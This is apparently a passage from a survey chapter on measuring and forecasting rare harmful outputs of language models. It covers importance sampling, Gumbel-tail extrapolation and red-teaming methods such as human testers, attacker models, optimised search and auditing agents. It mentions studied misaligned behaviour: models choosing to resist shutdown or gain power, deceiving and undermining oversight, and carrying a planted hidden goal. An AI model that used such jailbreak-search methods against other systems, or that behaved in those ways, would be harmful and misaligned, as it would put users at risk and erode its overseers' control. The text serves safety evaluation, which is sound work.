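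The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold on another story prompt, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Reusing the samples from the steered model gave an error of 58 per cent, up from 3 per cent with the original threshold. That model had learned to produce strongly toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted as harmful. The best versions of the weighted ensemble had errors of 1 or 2 per cent.

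### Rewriting an answer step by step

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from physics that doesn't need a second model. It starts with one output, cuts it off at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then decides whether to keep the new version or go back to the old one, with a preference for versions that score higher on the property of interest. Repeating this many times produces outputs in proportion to

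P(y) × e^(b × score)

where b sets the strength of the preference. With b = 0.5, for example, an output that scores 14 gets a boost e^5, or about 148, times as large as one that scores 4. Dorman and colleagues ran the process with several values of b and combined the results with some ordinary samples. Since they knew how strongly each run favoured high scores, they could undo the preference and recover the original probabilities.

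Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a model with 8 million parameters, using one story prompt for the main results and others for comparison. They measured how hard the stories were to read and the probability the model assigned to them, but did not study harm. Plain sampling and the new method each generated about 400 million tokens, but the new method reached far more extreme stories and estimated frequencies several orders of magnitude lower. Doubling the number of steps changed some of the lowest estimates considerably, so the researchers consider only the order of magnitude reliable.

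The hardest stories to read often repeated one syllable dozens of times. Dorman and colleagues suggest that software could count repeated tokens while the model is still writing, as a warning sign that takes little compute to check. Collecting rare outputs can therefore help with detection as well as estimation.

In its basic form, the method needs only the model's outputs, so outside researchers could use it on a proprietary model. But it depends on a score that rises gradually, and a judge that labels outputs only as harmful or harmless doesn't show which refusals are closest to becoming harmful. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000, though they were comparing it with their own method.

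### Limits of the estimates

Steering requires access to a model's activations, and calculating the weights requires its token probabilities. Developers have both for their own models, but outside testers usually don't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses this by splitting a rare event into stages of increasing severity and multiplying the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. If each of four stages had a probability of 1 in 10, the event would have a probability of 1 in 10,000, but measuring each stage would take far fewer samples than measuring the event directly. This method also depends on a graded score.

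Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge labels outputs harmful, including false alarms, so it doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge occasionally flags a refusal and the samples come from a model that seldom refuses, the flagged refusals will be rare in the samples but have large weights. Most runs will then miss them, and a few will give estimates that are much too high.

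The models in the StrongREJECT experiments were also small and answered without writing out their reasoning first. Angell and colleagues show that the same formula applies to models that do reason first, with the weight covering both the reasoning and the answer. But the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the weights would probably vary much more. For a conversation with several turns, the tester would also have to simulate the user's replies, and the estimate would depend on how realistic those replies were.

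Each estimate applies only to the exact prompt tested. When Angell and colleagues reworded requests without trying to evade refusal, some estimates changed by several orders of magnitude.

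## Forecasting failures among untested prompts

Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4's elicitation probability for one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million. Another language model reworded the question in 25 ways, and the estimate for the worst rewording was 0.19.

Developers can't test every wording, but they can forecast failures among untested prompts by testing a sample from the same population.

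### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from the population, collects one output for each, and finds no harmful outputs. If the average elicitation probability in the population is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^300. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

(1 − q)^300 = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

As with repeated samples from a single prompt, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that q is below about 1 per cent. After n independent tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three".

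For a service that receives a million prompts a day, an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate still allows up to 10,000 harmful outputs a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent draws from the population of prompts. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests would not qualify, because the 300 tests cover only ten requests.

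A sample too small to contain any failures also looks the same whether the true probability of failure is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

Elicitation probabilities contain more information than a count of failures because they show how close each prompt came to producing a harmful output. Jones and colleagues use them to forecast failures among untested prompts.

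### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of m tested prompts and forecast three quantities for a larger number, n, of prompts in use:

worst-prompt risk = the largest of p(x₁), …, p(xₙ)

behaviour frequency = the share of prompts with p(x) > τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

A prompt counts as producing the behaviour routinely if its elicitation probability is above the threshold τ. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each prompt once.

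For example, suppose three prompts have elicitation probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001. The worst-prompt risk is 0.5, and with τ = 0.1, the behaviour frequency is 1/3. The aggregate risk is 1 − 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 0.505, nearly all of it from the first prompt. In some of Jones and colleagues' experiments, aggregate risk was high even though no single prompt had a high elicitation probability, as in the earlier example of a million prompts a day.

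The forecasts of all three quantities use the same function. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds:

P(p(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

Q(1,000), for instance, is the cut-off for the top 0.1 per cent of prompts. The forecast of worst-prompt risk among n prompts is Q(n). To forecast behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues find the number of prompts at which Q reaches τ and divide one by that number. For aggregate risk, they simulate n prompts, using test results for most of them and forecast values for the rare ones beyond the test's range.

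### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A test of 1,000 prompts provides a rough measurement of Q(1,000), but none of Q(100,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues use what they call the Gumbel-tail method. They first convert each elicitation probability to a score, using natural logarithms:

s = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Let S(s) be the share of prompts that score above s. The method assumes that, among high scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

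log S(s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score s(n) that one prompt in n exceeds, they set the share to 1/n:

log(1/n) = −log n = a × s(n) + b

s(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints the last line with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the formula with the correct sign. Converting the score back to a probability completes the forecast:

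Q(n) = e^(−e^(−s(n)))

A consequence of these formulas makes the method easier to follow. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that the top 1 per cent of tested prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 per cent have at least 10⁻⁴. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. The forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third:

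| Share of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 6 | 0.000001 | Test |
| Top 0.1% | 4 | 0.0001 | Test |
| Top 0.01% | 2.67 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 1.78 | 0.017 | Forecast |

The expected worst-prompt risk is therefore about 0.002 among 10,000 prompts and 0.017 among 100,000. The same line can be used to forecast behaviour frequencies, with about one prompt in 51,000 expected to exceed a threshold of τ = 0.01.

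The formula for s(n) gives the same result. The two test points give a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52, so for 10,000 prompts

s(10,000) = −(9.21 − 19.52) / (−5.68) ≈ −1.81

which converts to a probability of about 0.002. With the sign as printed in the paper, the answer would be 0.99.

Extrapolating the probabilities themselves would be simpler, but it would soon give values above 1, which are impossible. In the example, the elicitation probability rose a hundredfold between the first two rows. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 0.01, then 1, then 100.

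The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a high score falls in an approximately straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues expect this type because of an analogy with training, in which a model's average error tends to fall as a power of the amount of computation. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. They didn't check which of the three types fitted best in each case, and list doing so as a possible improvement.

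### Accuracy on requests for dangerous information

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts intended to draw out the information. The researchers then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-prompt risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, which had received only the first stage of training.

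The "log-normal" method, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test, so it depends mainly on typical prompts. The Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores.

| Worst-prompt forecasts | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten corresponds to a factor of about 50, and 2.4 to a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time overall, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the overall figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. The method therefore seems fairly accurate most of the time but occasionally very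 inaccurate.

The Gumbel-tail method's average error fell by about 0.7 powers of ten as the test grew from 100 prompts to 1,000, while the log-normal method hardly improved. A likely reason is that the Gumbel-tail method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. Those scores are the top 10 per cent of a 100-prompt test but the top 1 per cent of a 1,000-prompt test, where the line should fit better.

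The methods differed much more for behaviour frequency, where Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a keyword that indicated the behaviour. They made forecasts only when fewer than one prompt in m exceeded the threshold, so the test contained almost no direct evidence of the behaviour. The average error was 0.8 powers of ten (a factor of about 6) for the Gumbel-tail method and 3.7 (a factor of about 4,500) for the log-normal method. For aggregate risk, forecast from tests of 1,000 prompts, the average errors were 1.3 and 2.5 powers of ten, respectively.

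Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The average error for worst-prompt risk was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 powers of ten when the highest value in the test was used as the forecast. Both errors are small partly because the highest elicitation probabilities were already large enough to measure with a few hundred samples, so they could not rise by many powers of ten.

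In some cases, no tested prompt had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a later prompt did. The method forecast this in 75 per cent of these cases. That figure leaves out false alarms, where the forecast exceeds 0.5 but no prompt's elicitation probability does.

Sampling also introduces a bias, because the highest measured values are partly due to chance. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have an elicitation probability of 0.01, and a tester samples 100 answers to each. The average prompt will produce one harmful answer, but the worst will probably produce five or six, giving it a measured value of 0.05 or 0.06. A line fitted to the ten highest values will then extrapolate from differences due entirely to chance. More samples per prompt would reduce the problem, as would the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues use.

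### Misaligned actions and red-teaming budgets

The method can also forecast the effect of system prompts. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 of them, each giving an assistant a particular personality and a field, such as sales or medicine. They combined these with 107 multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown or gaining power. The elicitation probability was the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose that answer.

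For single questions, the average absolute error in worst-prompt risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. A forecast would be most useful when no tested system prompt has made the misaligned answer more likely than the other, but the advantage was smaller in those cases, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods were about equally accurate. They also warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect how it would behave in an open-ended situation.

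A red-teamer with a fixed budget could use the forecasts to decide which model should write the prompts. A stronger model may write more effective prompts, but a cheaper one can write many more for the same money. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku in 223 combinations of test size, budget and relative cost, assuming Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much. They tested between 100 and 1,000 prompts from each model, then forecast which model would produce the prompt with the highest elicitation probability if given the whole budget.

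The forecast was correct 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was correct 79 per cent of the time. In one case, Sonnet's prompts were more effective and improved faster as their number grew, but the method correctly favoured Haiku because the budget would buy ten times as many Haiku prompts.

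### Why the forecasts can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum found three main sources of error in the Gumbel-tail method when the test and later prompts come from the same population.

Chance affects the ten highest scores, so a line fitted through them will have a slightly wrong slope even if the tail is perfectly straight, and extending the line magnifies the error. The usual way of assigning shares to ranked scores also makes forecasts too high on average. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts of worst-prompt risk were too high about two thirds of the time.

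The tail may also be curved. The forecast will be too high if high scores become rare faster than the straight line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The most serious errors can come from a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an effective jailbreak. Even a random test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none, but 90,000 prompts in use will contain about nine. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them doesn't show how the model responds to the jailbreak.

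Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, which is a much narrower behaviour than giving a harmful answer. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. A forecast can therefore fail badly even when it covers only about eight times as many prompts as it was based on.

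These results differ from those of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were usually too high. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a given substance from one set of instructions, so the prompts varied less than real users' prompts do, and the tests were less likely to miss an important kind of prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can forecast the rare scores. They propose changing the model rather than the forecasting method, by training it so that its highest scores lie closer to the line.

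One experiment used a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Optimised jailbreaks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training, and also made leaks much less likely. This training included a safeguard against making the model riskier. Without the safeguard, training reduced the forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

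On the toxic prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum used a milder form of training, meant to change the model as little as possible, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, because the training may lower the score without making the model safer.

### Forecasting from rewordings

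Angell and colleagues made a forecast without relying on a straight line. They estimated an elicitation probability for each of 7,725 prompts, which were 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They then randomly assigned 30 per cent of the prompts to a test set and used it to forecast the worst-prompt risk among the other 70 per cent.

Let F(τ) be the share of tested prompts with an elicitation probability of τ or less. If n new prompts are independent draws from the same population, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

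1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 0.2 per cent of tested prompts exceed 0.1, then F(0.1) = 0.998. The chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds 0.1 is 1 − 0.998^1,000, or about 86 per cent.

Angell and colleagues found that these forecasts closely matched the results for the remaining prompts at different thresholds. However, the random split made the task fairly easy. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the chance that none of them landed in the test set was 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. Nearly all 309 requests therefore appeared in both sets, and the experiment tested forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests. Putting all the rewordings of a request in the same set would have been a harder test.

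The formula also can't forecast elicitation probabilities above the highest one in the test. For any threshold τ above that value, F(τ) equals 1, so the formula gives zero chance of a prompt exceeding it, however many prompts the model receives. But by the rule of three, finding no such prompt among about 2,300 is still consistent with a share of up to 0.13 per cent, even if all the prompts are independent. At that share, 1,000 new prompts would have about a 73 per cent chance of including at least one.

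The straight-line method can extrapolate further, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using their own estimates of harmful output in place of the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues relied on, but they did not test this.

### Estimating a frequency without finding a failure

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, studied how to estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a model produce a particular token. They used models with only one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. Wu and Hilton generated each prompt by drawing its tokens independently, for example from English words or pieces of Python code.

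To find the true probability of each output token, the researchers ran the models on about 4.3 billion random prompts for each type of text. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and tried to estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, simply counting how often the model produced a given token would nearly always have given zero.

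Two of the methods applied importance sampling to prompts instead of outputs. They searched for prompts that made the token more likely, then corrected for having chosen those prompts. The other two methods recorded the model's calculations on ordinary prompts and extrapolated from them, without needing to find any prompt that produced the token.

The better extrapolation method splits the model's final activations into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose a model produces the rare token whenever two numbers add up to more than 10, and three random prompts give the pairs (6, 1), (2, 5) and (1, 3). None of these pairs adds up to more than 10, but combining every first number with every second number gives nine pairs, and one of them, (6, 5), adds up to 11. So the estimated probability is 1/9. With 65,536 prompts, the same procedure gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate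 will be wrong if the two parts aren't independent, for instance if a high first number never occurs with a high second one.

The importance-sampling methods were the most accurate overall. The method that recombines activations came next, and the simpler extrapolation method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. These results come from tiny models, artificial prompts and single tokens, so they are only weak evidence about harmful answers from a modern chatbot.

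Wu and Hilton nevertheless consider extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling works only if the search finds prompts that cause the failure. The probability of a failure can be easy to estimate even when such prompts are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a particular code, but if the function behaves randomly, the probability that a random input will produce it is 1 in 2^256.

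### Using a forecast

In the earlier example, one prompt in 100,000 was forecast to have an elicitation probability of at least 0.017. A developer might delay a release or add a filter in response, but the forecast doesn't reveal the prompt's wording or subject. The developer can examine the highest-scoring test prompts for clues, although the worst prompt in deployment may be of a different kind.

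All these forecasts also assume that future prompts will come from the tested population. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that users may adapt their prompts to the model. In their tests, they extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but have not tested this because generating so many would cost too much.

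The choice of prompt population can change the result considerably. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often random prompts cause models to write extremely long or repetitive answers. The researchers generated the prompts using the numbers that a separate language model assigns to tokens, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. They therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

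An operator could also update a forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among the prompts received so far and using it to forecast how much longer the risk will stay low. The operator could then test each forecast against the next batch of prompts, using data from actual use. But estimating elicitation probabilities for live prompts takes more than the one answer each user receives.

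## How red teams search for failing inputs

A developer can forecast that some untested prompt will probably fail without knowing which one. A red team searches for that prompt using a source of candidate prompts, a target model that answers them, a judge that labels the answers, and a rule for choosing what to try next.

Unlike testing a random sample, red-teaming uses the model's earlier responses to choose the next input. When a response seems close to a failure, the red-teamer tries a similar input. This finds failures sooner, but the share of attempts that produce harmful outputs then depends on how the red-teamer searches as well as on the model.

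The main kinds of search need different things and tend to miss different failures:

| Kind of search | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Paid time, and expertise in specialist subjects | Strings that nobody would type, and subjects that don't occur to the testers |
| Prompts written by another model | A model willing to write them, and an automated judge | Kinds of prompt that the writing model rarely produces |
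| Evolutionary or gradient-guided search | A numerical score for each attempt, many runs of the target and, for gradients, its parameters | Readable prompts, and failures that the score doesn't measure |
| Auditing agents | Simulated users and tools, and instructions on what to investigate | Behaviour that the instructions don't cover |

### Human testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 conversations in which 324 crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's models behave badly. Anthropic published the conversations the same year. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances to catch a failure. The crowdworkers rated about 35 per cent of their own attempts as successful.

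Most testers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. At that rate, pay for the whole collection would have totaled about $58,000 to $74,000, or about $4.30 to $5.40 per success.

The testers also judged their own success, and other people often disagreed with them. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between the reviewers and the original tester was 0.32 for ratings from 0 to 4, and 0.49 for a simple choice between success and failure.

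The collection covers less than its size suggests. About 50 people wrote roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and some of them reused one template with different words, which let them finish more paid tasks. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful code, although their training data included Python code. The collection also lacks a kind of role-play attack that Anthropic's staff found to be successful in informal tests.

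Human testers still compare well with automated ones. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), they succeeded on 98 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 93 and 91 per cent for the two best model attackers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that people have also invented strategies that automated searches don't usually find, such as spreading a request over several turns.

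When testers succeed against every model, they can compare models by the time needed rather than the success rate. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found jailbreaks for every system it has examined. Within six months, the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The time also depends on the kind of harm, with about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

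### Prompts written by another model

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues replaced the human testers with a language model. It wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier labelled the answers as offensive or not. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the half a million questions, or 3.7 per cent.

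A model wrote these questions from a single short instruction and did not learn from the results. Perez and colleagues then used the questions that drew offensive replies to guide the search. In one version, they added those questions to the instruction as examples. In another, they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for such questions and so made it more likely to write similar ones. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40 per cent of the time.

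Human testers wrote offensive questions more often than the model did. In an older collection of human attacks, 36 per cent of the questions were offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent of those the model wrote from a single instruction and at most 19 per cent of those it wrote after reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues conclude that human and model testing focus on different failures and complement each other.

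More recent methods train a model specifically to find prompts for a given behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call such models investigators. Some of the researchers work at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory. An investigator receives a description or example of the behaviour and tries to write prompts in proportion to

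P(prompt | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | prompt) × P(prompt)

The first factor on the right is the elicitation probability, and the second is how likely the prompt is as a piece of text. Suppose prompt A has an elicitation probability of 0.9 and prompt B only 0.1, but B is 100 times as likely as text. If we count A's likelihood as 1, the product is 0.9 for A and 10 for B, so a perfect investigator would write B about 11 times as often. A search that considered only the elicitation probability would choose A.

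This is an approximate way of working backwards from a model's behaviour to a text that would produce it. Li and colleagues report success rates of 100 per cent on the harmful requests in AdvBench and 85 per cent at making the target model invent facts.

A general-purpose model can also attack other models without special training. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) told four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models in multi-turn conversations, then left them to plan and carry out the attacks on their own. An earlier record of the study gives an overall success rate of 97.14 per cent on 70 harmful requests. That is 68 out of 70, so the figure may be the share of requests for which at least one of the 36 pairs of models succeeded, in which case the average for a single pair could be much lower.

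### Optimised search

A gradient-guided search uses the target's parameters to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a chosen output more likely. It tries the most promising changes, keeps the best result and repeats. An evolutionary search needs only a score for each prompt. It makes many variants of a set of prompts, keeps those with the highest scores and varies them again.

Both methods can find strings of gibberish that human testers would miss. Perez and colleagues avoided such strings because they wanted to find failures that ordinary users might encounter.

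Attacks on strong models now depend heavily on learning from earlier attempts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the hundreds of thousands of attempts. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successful attempts came from attacks that revised the prompt in response to the model's answers.

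Three judge models checked every apparent success in that study and decided by majority vote. This should remove many false alarms, but it can't recover failures that the original judge missed.

### Agents that audit a model

Some failures appear only over a long conversation or when a model uses tools. Anthropic's open-source program *Petri* (2025) tests for these failures with an AI agent that talks to the target model over many turns and simulates users and tools. The program then scores and summarises the target's behaviour.

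Researchers tell the agent what to investigate by writing "seed instructions". Anthropic tried 111 of them on each of 14 leading models and saw behaviour including deception, attempts to undermine human oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic says a researcher can test a hypothesis with only minutes of hands-on work.

That lets researchers test ideas they already have with little effort, but the seed instructions still limit where the agent looks. The failing input is also harder to define than in a single-prompt test, because it includes the whole conversation up to the failure, with the target's earlier answers and the simulated tool results. If a researcher runs the same seed instruction again, the conversation may go differently and the failure may not occur.

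### Success and diversity

Perez and colleagues' most successful search was also one of the least varied. The model found one subject that worked and kept generating questions about it, so 78 per cent of the search's questions contained the word "invisible".

Rewarding a search only for its success rate encourages it to repeat prompts that already work. Suppose one search sends the same prompt 1,000 times and gets 900 harmful outputs, while another sends 1,000 different prompts and gets 50. The first has a much higher success rate, 90 per cent against 5 per cent, but it has found only one failing prompt, while the second has found 50.

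Perez and colleagues limited the repetition by penalising the trained model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied as those of paid human testers and about as likely to draw offensive replies.

Attack prompts still lose variety with newer models. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model with 14 billion parameters while training its target to resist. As training went on, the attacker succeeded more often, but its prompts for the same request became more alike.

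A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* by Tava (2026), looks for the cause. It measures diversity retention, which compares the spread of prompts from the trained attacker with the spread from the untrained one, where 1 means no loss. After 12 rounds, retention was 0.891 when the target kept learning and 0.496 when the target stayed the same. Continuing to train the target therefore delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it.

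Prompts that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than prompts that resembled earlier failures. The attacker received a reward only for success, so training pushed it towards prompts like the ones that had already worked. The size of the training steps made little difference.

However, success and variety don't always conflict. Among the trained attackers compared in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied successful prompts, although the untrained model's successful prompts were, on average, slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. A weak attacker may succeed in only a few ways, so becoming more capable can add variety even if further training on the same reward reduces it.

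### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues tested how well the abilities of the attacker and target models predict the success of a search. The current version of the study covers more than 600 pairs of models, with 29 targets and four attack methods. The first version covered more than 500 pairs and two methods.

In one study, researchers removed the safety training of 22 open models so that the models would agree to act as attackers. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers used the results of the best attack method.

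To measure ability, Panfilov and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They converted the share of correct answers to a logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

The constants k and b differ between targets. For a typical target, k was 1.73 and b was −0.79. If both models have the same score, the gap is 0 and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31 per cent.

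Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast how well human testers would do against stronger models, assuming that a human would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. The formula gives these results:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate for a human tester |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 2% |

For a target that scores 0.95, the constants in the first version give 14 per cent instead of 11, so adding two attack methods changed the forecast only slightly. But the study included no human testers. A person may learn from one request how to succeed with another, which the automated attacks did not do, and a test of academic knowledge may measure this skill poorly.

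The gap predicted success fairly well for most of the models. The targets' MMLU-Pro scores accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the highest success rate against each target (R² = 0.83). A curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to Qwen2.5 models also came close to the results for leading proprietary models left out of the fit.

The 83 per cent figure excludes four early Llama models, which resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores. Panfilov and colleagues think these models' safety training was unusually strict or included training against attacks. Developers can therefore make a model harder to jailbreak without making it more capable.

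Davies reports a much weaker relationship, with capability accounting for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvements in safety to engineering rather than greater capability. Part of the disagreement may arise because Panfilov and colleagues included some very weak models, and the effect of capability is easier to see across a wide range. They also gave every target the same system prompt, which removed one of the ways developers protect their products.

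The attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on social-science questions than with their scores on science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that skill in persuasion helps, although a correlation can't establish this. They also found that a better judge inside the search helped only to pick out the best of the 25 prompts, not to improve them, and made almost no difference if someone checked all 25 afterwards.

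Even an accurate curve predicts only the share of requests for which a search will succeed, not which requests those will be or which prompts will work.

### What a search proves

If an output is correctly judged harmful, it shows that the prompt can produce harmful outputs. Red teams have to repeat the prompt to learn how often it does, so the number of attempts is part of the evidence.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret than a successful one. Perez and colleagues say that finding no failures is evidence of low risk for the kind of prompts tested. The rule of three would turn a result of no failures into an upper limit on the failure rate, but only if the prompts were drawn at random. A search may try a million prompts and still cover very little if they repeat the same few ideas.

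Red teams can measure coverage by planting faults in a model and counting how many the search finds. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three auditing agents that were tested this way. One of them uncovered a hidden goal that had been planted in a model. The researchers also use the agents to help audit new Claude models.

Suppose a tester thinks that there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a certain kind of fault. If the search finds 80 per cent of planted faults of that kind but finds none in this model, the chance falls to

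0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If the search finds only 10 per cent of planted faults, the same calculation gives 47 per cent, so the tester has learned almost nothing. The result also depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, because a fault that a researcher thought to plant may be easier to find than one nobody expected.

A search can also find failures that are too rare to matter in ordinary use. Suppose an optimised prompt elicits a harmful output with probability 0.9, but only one in 10^15 user prompts would match it by chance. At a million prompts a day, this failure would occur on average about once every 3 million years. But the prompt's rarity in ordinary traffic offers no protection if attackers can run the same search or copy a published result.

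Searches that look for realistic prompts can provide evidence about ordinary use as well. If P(x) is the probability that a user sends the prompt x, the average elicitation probability must be at least

Σ P(x) × p(x), summed over the failing prompts found

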